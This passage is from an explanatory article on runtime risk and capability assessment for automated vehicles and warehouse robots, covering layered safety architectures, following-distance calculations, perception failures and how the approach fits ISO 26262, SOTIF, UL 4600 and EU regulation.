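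On the capability side, suppose the uncertainty is acceptable for people up to 60 metres away in clear weather but only up to 25 metres in fog. With a response time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 60 metres from about 86 km/h, but within 25 metres only from about 52 km/h. The car has to slow down in fog because it can guarantee less. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a platoon that increases its minimum distance for a similar reason.

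They warn that the two assessments may overlap here and engineers must divide the work between them carefully. If both allow for the same fog, the car slows down more than necessary. The outcome could be worse if each assessment's engineers assume that the other one deals with fog.

### The layers

Schneider and colleagues surround the machine learning component with other channels, each easier to understand and check than the one before. The main function may use a trained network to perceive the road and plan a path. A supervisor monitors the main function's behaviour and may also use AI, for example to predict what a cyclist will do. A simple, conventionally engineered mechanism behind both is responsible for safety.

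Feth, Schneider and Adler based their example supervisor on an existing standard for forward collision mitigation systems. It uses thresholds for time to collision, so engineers can read and test the logic with ordinary methods. A threshold cannot account for a child who is about to run after a ball, but a more elaborate supervisor might. Ideally, the outer layers should work so well that the last one rarely has to act.

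Normal driving therefore provides little evidence about the last layer, which is the most important one. If that layer acts once in 100,000 kilometres, a test fleet will record about ten interventions in a million kilometres, so engineers must provoke dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track to find out how well the layer works.

### The following distance as an example

Schneider and colleagues use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules, to show what runtime adjustment could achieve. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye introduced the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can avoid every accident, because others may crash into it, so the rules aim to ensure that an automated car never causes one. One rule sets the minimum following distance as the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's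 braking distance, the same formula that Reich, Schneider and colleagues used for their truck platoon.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In that half-second it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. If it is sure of braking at 4 m/s², the minimum distance in metres is

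*d* = 10.25 + 21² / (2 × 4) − 20² / (2 × 8) ≈ 40.4.

If it is sure of braking at 6 m/s², the distance is

*d* = 10.25 + 21² / (2 × 6) − 20² / (2 × 8) = 22.0.

If an engineer must set one braking rate for all weather, it has to be the lower one, and the car then keeps a 40-metre gap even on a dry road. A car that can establish its current braking ability may shorten the gap to 22 metres when conditions allow. Schneider and colleagues note that human drivers often break the RSS rules in ordinary traffic. Cars that follow the rules strictly may therefore drive too cautiously, which does not necessarily make them safer and may even make them less safe. The researchers propose using the results of both assessments to adjust the parameters.

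Adjusting the rear car's braking rate depends on the state of its own brakes and the grip of the road, which sensors can measure at least in part. Adjusting the front car's rate requires predicting how hard another vehicle will brake. If a risk model indicates that the front car will not brake harder than 6 m/s², the 22 metres shrink to about 14, but the front car is still physically able to brake at 8 m/s².

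### One missed pedestrian, two blind channels

In the 2024 architecture, the main function and dynamic risk management both use the output of the same perception system. If the camera and its network miss a pedestrian, the main function plans a path through that person, and dynamic risk management rates the path as safe.

Wolf (2024), who also works at Fraunhofer IESE, acknowledges in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* that dependence on the main function's perception is an open challenge, since even decisions that consider the wider situation rely on uncertain inputs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes more generally that shared causes can make redundancy less effective and leave a high risk. Suppose two channels each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If a tenth of each channel's misses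 come from a cause that affects both, such as glare on a shared camera, the rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Schneider and colleagues reply that the uncertainty estimate should make the car drive more cautiously when glare or fog makes a miss more likely. This helps only if the monitor detects the bad conditions, and some misses occur in good light. Their second reply is to assign responsibility for safety to other, redundant channels, and Schneider's slides list diverse redundancy as one option. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly call for every object to be detectable by at least two independent sensing subsystems.

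In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (2018), Feth, Mohammed Naveed Akram and others at Fraunhofer IESE worked on such a channel. They trained a network to estimate risk directly from stereo camera images, as a complement to systems that use radar or lidar. They used about 106,000 scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and a deliberately crude risk measure, scaled from 0 to 1, that rises as the distance to the nearest vehicle ahead shrinks relative to the car's own speed. In one scene the network estimated 0.38 when the true value was 0.36, but in another it estimated 0.39 when the true value was 0.75. Both estimates would have triggered an alarm, because their alarm threshold of 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 0.03 on this scale. But in the second scene, a car that set its safety margin in proportion to the estimate would have kept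 about half the margin it needed.

Giving the last layer its own sensor is probably the best way to keep it from missing the same things as the other layers. A radar can trigger emergency braking even when the camera network fails to recognise a person. Wolf objects that such component-level solutions ignore the wider situation and work only in very limited circumstances. The separate sensor therefore solves only part of the problem, and the car still needs good shared perception for everything the simple mechanism cannot handle.

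### When the estimate is wrong

An adjustable margin may be too small if a sensor misjudges the road, while a fixed worst-case margin still holds. In the illustration, suppose the rear car keeps a distance of 22 metres based on braking at 6 m/s², but wet leaves reduce its actual braking to 4 m/s². If the front car makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 44 km/h under the formula's other assumptions. With the fixed margin of 40 metres, it would have stopped in time.

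Schneider and colleagues reply that parts of dynamic risk management need not meet a demanding integrity level, because the last layer is still there. They admit that whether engineers can find safety measures for AI-based risk models as effective as those for conventional software is an open research question. They are more confident about capability assessment, which engineers can build to a high integrity level with familiar methods. Their co-author Adler (2020) had conceded in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it was still unclear how to assure that a system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

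The reply about the last layer leaves a problem. If that layer enforces 40 metres, the car can never use the shorter distance, and the performance gain is lost. If it permits 22 metres, it relies on the estimate of braking ability, which must then be as trustworthy as the layer itself. A last layer that brakes only when a crash is imminent would avoid this dependence, but it might only make the crash less severe.

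Arguably, the most defensible arrangement is to let only high-integrity capability checks relax a margin and to allow AI-based predictions only to tighten it. A prediction error would then usually cause delay or discomfort. This arrangement would sacrifice some of the performance that Schneider and colleagues hope for, especially the part that comes from predicting what other people will do.

### When braking is dangerous

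A simple last layer usually brakes, but braking is not always the safest action. Wolf describes an off-road vehicle that climbs a slope and suddenly detects an obstacle. Its collision avoidance slows it down, the wheels lose their grip, and it starts to slide and may roll over. Hitting the obstacle and stopping later on better ground can be less dangerous, and Wolf says expert drivers do this.

In his second case, a car on a motorway follows another at the RSS distance. The front car swerves at the last moment around a broken-down truck, leaving the following car facing a stationary obstacle. With the numbers above, the following car needs 47 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² but has only about 22. At 4 m/s² it needs about 65 and has 40. It is 25 metres short either way, because the formula deducts the distance the front car would have needed to brake. A larger braking reserve therefore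 does not solve the problem. The car has to detect the truck earlier or infer from the traffic that something is wrong.

Both cases support dynamic risk assessment, since a system that compares the risks of several actions can reject braking on the slope or slow down before it reaches the truck. They also expose a weakness of the layers, because a simpler last mechanism is easier to verify but less able to distinguish when braking helps from when it causes a rollover. Wolf doubts that engineers can solve this by listing more special cases, because the specification will always be incomplete. He suggests combining dynamic risk management with behaviour-based robotics, in which many small control modules run in parallel and the system continuously weighs their conflicting goals. He concedes that this approach does not yet cover systematic risk assessment.

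### What the trials measured

The result closest to a safety measurement comes from *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a paper from outside Fraunhofer. The researchers calculated risk at runtime from bow-tie diagrams, which show how threats lead to a hazard, how the hazard leads to consequences, and where safeguards apply. In the CARLA simulator, the estimated likelihood of a collision correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. This supports the premise that software can estimate risk usefully during operation. The researchers did not use the estimates to switch controllers or start contingency plans, which they left to future work, so they did not show that acting on the estimates prevents collisions.

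For *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), Reich, Gerber and colleagues, including Schneider, worked with Hitachi on mobile robots that share warehouses with people. Existing designs either separate the two or stop a robot whenever its path crosses a worst-case zone around a worker. The new design replaces the fixed zone with models of the current risk and of the robot's capabilities. Fraunhofer IESE's most concrete figure is a predicted 20 per cent reduction in movement time where people and robots move in similar directions. The institute evaluated the concept in simulation and did not publish a comparison of injuries or near misses.

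The largest project was LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), which Fraunhofer IESE, its sister institute IKS and the University of York began in 2021. IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on recognising situations and monitoring uncertainties, and York developed the safety arguments. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), the partners wanted automated cars to drive both faster and more safely, and studied robotaxis and motorway pilots. Adler, who managed the project at IESE, said that the approach already worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. He said that it still needed work for complex traffic.

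LOPAAS ended in June 2024. Fraunhofer IESE's *Groundbreaking safety standards for autonomous systems* (2024) lists a reference architecture and contributions to standards among the results. In it, Adler says that vehicles can now react flexibly to a truck that suddenly stops on the motorway, but the announcement gives no collision rate or measured gain in speed. The project therefore produced a design and showed at most that it is feasible.

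In another project, the robotics laboratory RRLab in Kaiserslautern and Fraunhofer IESE planned to combine their risk models for an autonomous shuttle bus in pedestrian zones. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* lists both simulation and the real bus as platforms for the planned tests, which are meant to determine the combined model's performance potential.

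## How the argument fits ISO 26262, SOTIF and UL 4600

A manufacturer that equips a driverless shuttle with dynamic risk management still has to convince an assessor, who judges the vehicle against recognised safety standards. Schneider thinks those standards have fallen behind. In 2022 he objected that they assume completely known systems and contexts. In 2024 he and his colleagues added that the standards offer "insufficient guidance" for cooperative automated systems, because committees wrote them when most systems were closed and had little automation.

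Both texts criticise standards in general. Two earlier papers that Schneider co-wrote are more specific. *Multi-aspect Safety Engineering for Highly Automated Driving* (Feth, Adler and colleagues, 2018) compared the steps needed to engineer a safe automated vehicle with the guidance in ISO 26262 and a preliminary version of ISO 21448 (SOTIF), and pointed out gaps. *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) discussed the ISO 26262 requirements for software and why neural networks could not yet meet them. Schneider does not appear to have published an assessment of UL 4600. This section therefore compares the three standards using the standards themselves and other engineers' accounts of them, and its conclusions are not Schneider's.

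A hypothetical accident shows what each standard covers. A shuttle travels at 30 km/h in fog. With a response time of half a second and braking limited to 3 m/s² to protect standing passengers, it needs about 16 metres to stop. It recognises a pedestrian in its path only at 12 metres, and hits the person at about 17 km/h.

### ISO 26262: a faulty camera

ISO 26262 applies if a fault caused the late recognition. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) explains that the standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Suppose the camera freezes and keeps sending an old image of an empty road. Engineers should have foreseen this at design time, assigned the hazard an integrity level from A to D, and built in protection to match that level. For example, each image could carry a running number, and the shuttle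 would brake if the number stopped changing.

Such protection works at runtime, so ISO 26262 already allows a machine to assess its own condition after approval. Dynamic capability assessment adds more possible responses. If the camera freezes, the shuttle might continue at walking pace on radar alone instead of stopping in a junction. The manufacturer would have to show that radar is sufficient at that speed, and that the logic that selects the response is as trustworthy as the hazard requires.

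Dynamic risk assessment is harder to fit into ISO 26262, which expects engineers to rate hazards during development. A shuttle that relaxed a safety requirement because the street looked empty would be redoing part of that rating itself, and the manufacturer would have to justify this without a procedure from the standard. Schneider and colleagues do not dispute that integrity levels work well against faults in hardware and conventional software, but they argue that dynamic risk management has a broader task, which includes working out what behaviour is safe.

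The detector's neural network raises a separate problem, because ISO 26262 builds confidence in software by requiring proven development methods, and Adler and colleagues found no agreed set of such methods for neural networks. They narrowed 885 publications to 43 and extracted ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for addressing them. Every challenge had at least one proposed method, but engineers did not yet know how much confidence each method justifies.

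In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that a longer list of methods would solve this. Functional safety standards do not state how effective their software measures must be, so nobody can check whether new measures for neural networks are equally effective. Networks for common classification tasks also err between once in ten and once in 1,000 cases, while a safety function at the highest integrity level of IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

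The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from December 2018. DIN's *Road vehicles* project page shows that work on a new version of Part 2, which covers safety management, began in October 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* page gives 14 October 2026 as the voting date for that part's draft.

### SOTIF: a working camera in fog

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), applies when the camera and computer work as designed but the detector is not good enough in fog. In the introduction, ISO (2022) requires the absence of unreasonable risk from failures and from inadequate specifications or performance. In the standard's terms, fog is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns such an inadequacy into dangerous behaviour.

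Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Driving Systems*, an account of a joint project with Hitachi, warned that SOTIF, whose preliminary version then concentrated on driver assistance, might not be broad enough for highly automated vehicles. The 2022 edition covers all levels of driving automation, and under it manufacturers should keep watching for new hazards once vehicles are on the road, so this criticism is now weaker.

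Under SOTIF, the shuttle's manufacturer would look for triggering conditions, test how well the detector works under them, and then improve the detector or restrict its use. A simple restriction is to forbid operation in fog, but a driverless shuttle then needs a runtime check for fog. Runtime assurance can make the restriction more precise. At 25 km/h the shuttle stops within 11.5 metres, so it could keep running in this fog if a runtime check confirmed that it could recognise people at 12 metres.

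Evidence for that knowledge is difficult to obtain. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a vehicle approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. The probability of failing to detect the pedestrian is critical, but the vehicle cannot measure it directly, so engineers have to use substitutes such as uncertainty estimates from the perception network, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. The manufacturer must then show that these substitutes follow the true miss rate closely enough.

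To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor overlooks dense fog on fewer than one foggy trip in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 independent foggy trips without an error. A shuttle that encounters fog on 40 days a year, with one independent trip each day, would need 75 years. A hundred shuttles in the same town would not gather this evidence a hundred times faster, because they would all drive through the same fog and their trips would not be independent. Test tracks and artificial fog can help, but the manufacturer must also show that artificial fog affects the detector as natural fog does.

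Burton, then at Fraunhofer IKS, lists dynamic risk management among the useful controls during operation. He says uncertainty estimates work only for uncertainty that engineers can express statistically. If a system does not detect that its knowledge is uncertain, protection has to come from outside it.

### UL 4600: the argument for the whole shuttle

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an assurance case that covers the system's entire life cycle. The shuttle's case would have to cover the frozen camera, the fog and maintenance, among other things. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) write that compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can serve as part of such a case. They describe UL 4600 as a means of checking that an assurance case is reasonably complete and well formed,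 though a well-formed case can still rest on weak evidence.

The standard also provides for feedback from the field through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to revisit the argument. If the case claims that the shuttle recognises pedestrians early enough to stop, one indicator could be the share of pedestrians it first recognises within its stopping distance, which gives warning before anybody is hurt. Another could be the number of collisions, which is easier to count but reveals a problem only after a collision has happened.

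UL 4600 is therefore the closest of the three to Schneider's argument, since it treats assurance as unfinished at release. But its indicators and his runtime checks serve different purposes. An indicator might show over several weeks that shuttles recognise people too late in fog, so that engineers can correct the design. Dynamic risk management would slow the shuttle within seconds but would not by itself correct a false assumption in the assurance case. If the fog model it uses is wrong, only feedback from the field is likely to expose the error.

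The size of the assurance case is another difficulty. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), engineers at the assurance company DNV, describe an attempt to write one for an autonomous ferry. A single argument for safe navigation proved impractical because it needed too many elements and because the companies sharing responsibility might not want to disclose details to each other. The engineers therefore divided the argument into modules that each guarantee something under stated assumptions. A conditional safety certificate has the same form, so it could serve as a module in a UL 4600 case, one that the machine can evaluate during operation. The manufacturer would still need evidence that the modules' assumptions are complete.

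### Newer standards for AI

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. According to ISO's page *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers safety-related systems with AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. Its central product is an assurance case, which Wolny and colleagues say manufacturers can include in a wider case and assess the whole under UL 4600. For the shuttle, ISO/PAS 8800 would help structure the evidence about the detector, which ISO 26262 leaves largely open. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026. Moritz Schneider of BMW (not Daniel Schneider), who works on the standard, told Hengl in *Interview with Moritz Schneider* that the revision had begun.

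The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 covers autonomous systems in all industries. It separates the safety of the overall solution, of the product and of its technical parts, and requires an assurance case. Schneider and colleagues point to two elements of his approach in the rule, a clause on supervisors that monitor the main function and a reference to Digital Dependability Identities. This shows that runtime assurance has gained some acceptance among standards writers, but it is not independent confirmation, because Fraunhofer IESE belonged to the group that drafted the rule and to UL 4600's review committee (Adler and Feth, 2020, *Which laws, standards, and research initiatives exist to make Artificial Intelligence*).

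### European law

When authorities in the European Union recognise a standard as harmonised, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, would cover a driverless forklift but not the shuttle on a public road, because road vehicles have their own approval rules.

Wolny and colleagues explain how the machinery regulation and the AI Act interact, as the law stood in 2025. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machinery regulation requires an outside body to assess it. The provider then has duties that include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Outside assessment is mandatory if the system continues to learn in operation. If it no longer learns after training, the requirement can depend on whether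 a harmonised standard exists for it, so two identical person detectors could face different duties depending on when that standard is ready. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, so manufacturers need to check these duties and their dates against the current text.

Whether a runtime safety mechanism learns matters for Schneider's argument. A conditional safety certificate switches between guarantees that experts approved at design time, so on this reading it does not learn. A risk model that adjusted its own probabilities from operating data would probably count as learning, and would need outside assessment.

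Wolny and colleagues also observe that neither law explains why meeting its requirements makes a product safe. They recommend using assurance cases to make that argument, but concede that empirical evidence for the value of such cases is weak.

### Who approves a judgement made in operation?

If a shuttle's software calculates that 25 km/h is safe in fog, no assessor has examined that result. A regulator might reasonably object that the system is approving its own operation.

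Schneider answers that experts approve the runtime model beforehand, as they do with conditional certificates. For the shuttle, they might permit 30 km/h if it can recognise people at 16 metres or more, 25 km/h at 12 to 16 metres, and no driving below 12 metres. The shuttle then decides only which of the three approved rules applies. This answer is convincing for a short list of rules and a well-tested visibility sensor, but less so for dynamic risk assessment. A model with ten situational features, each with four possible values, covers more than a million combinations, and an assessor can examine only a sample. The assessor could instead approve the three speed limits as maximums and restrict the model to reducing them.

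Approval in advance also doesn't settle what happens when the approved rules turn out to be wrong. One proposal is to update the assurance case using operating data. In an article for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, Adler and Kläs suggested building the case into the system's software, so that the system can monitor important claims and people can correct the argument early.

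Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, go further and calculate confidence in the claims while the system runs. They and their colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS express confidence as three numbers that add up to 1. From *r* successes and *s* failures they obtain

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

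Their traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty to allow for possible weaknesses in the test data. During operation, a monitor checks whether the detector misses too many of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises while there are no violations and drops immediately when one occurs. They depart from the standard statistical update to make confidence drop this quickly.

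The demonstration took place in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. A shuttle on the road would not have this information and would have to rely on the substitutes that Schubert and colleagues describe. Unless engineers write a separate claim for each condition, thousands of trips in sunshine could also raise confidence in the claim that the shuttle recognises pedestrians, even though those trips provide no evidence about fog.

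A confidence value also does not settle who decides. Adler and Klaes report that auditors still have no objective criteria that would lead them to the same verdict on an assurance case. They also cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for basing deployment decisions on existing techniques for quantifying confidence. A sensible compromise might be to restrict the shuttle automatically when confidence falls, but to require a person's approval before permitting anything new when confidence rises.

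That person would probably work for the manufacturer. In the interview with Hengl, Moritz Schneider of BMW favours laws that require companies to run a safety management system, as some United Nations vehicle regulations already do. The authority would then examine how the company finds and handles hazards, without having to approve each technical decision. This makes somebody accountable for runtime judgements, but the public has to trust the company's procedures.

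Another approach leaves the judgement to people but speeds up their work. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2 December 2026) reported on Mod2SDV, a recently launched project involving Jan Reich's department. The project partners want to determine automatically which safety evidence remains valid after a software update and which tests engineers must repeat. If an update improves the shuttle's detector, for example, engineers would retest pedestrian recognition but might reuse the evidence about the brakes.

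This fits existing approval practice better than a self-updating assurance case, because every change is checked before release. It cannot replace runtime assurance, because the shuttle must still check during operation how far it can see. It also depends on a correct record of which evidence relies on which software. If the improved detector takes 0.2 seconds longer to respond, the shuttle travels another 1.7 metres at 30 km/h before it brakes. The approved stopping distance of 16 metres is then no longer valid, even though the brake tests still are. Mod2SDV has announced its aims and methods but has not yet reported how reliably its analysis finds such dependencies.
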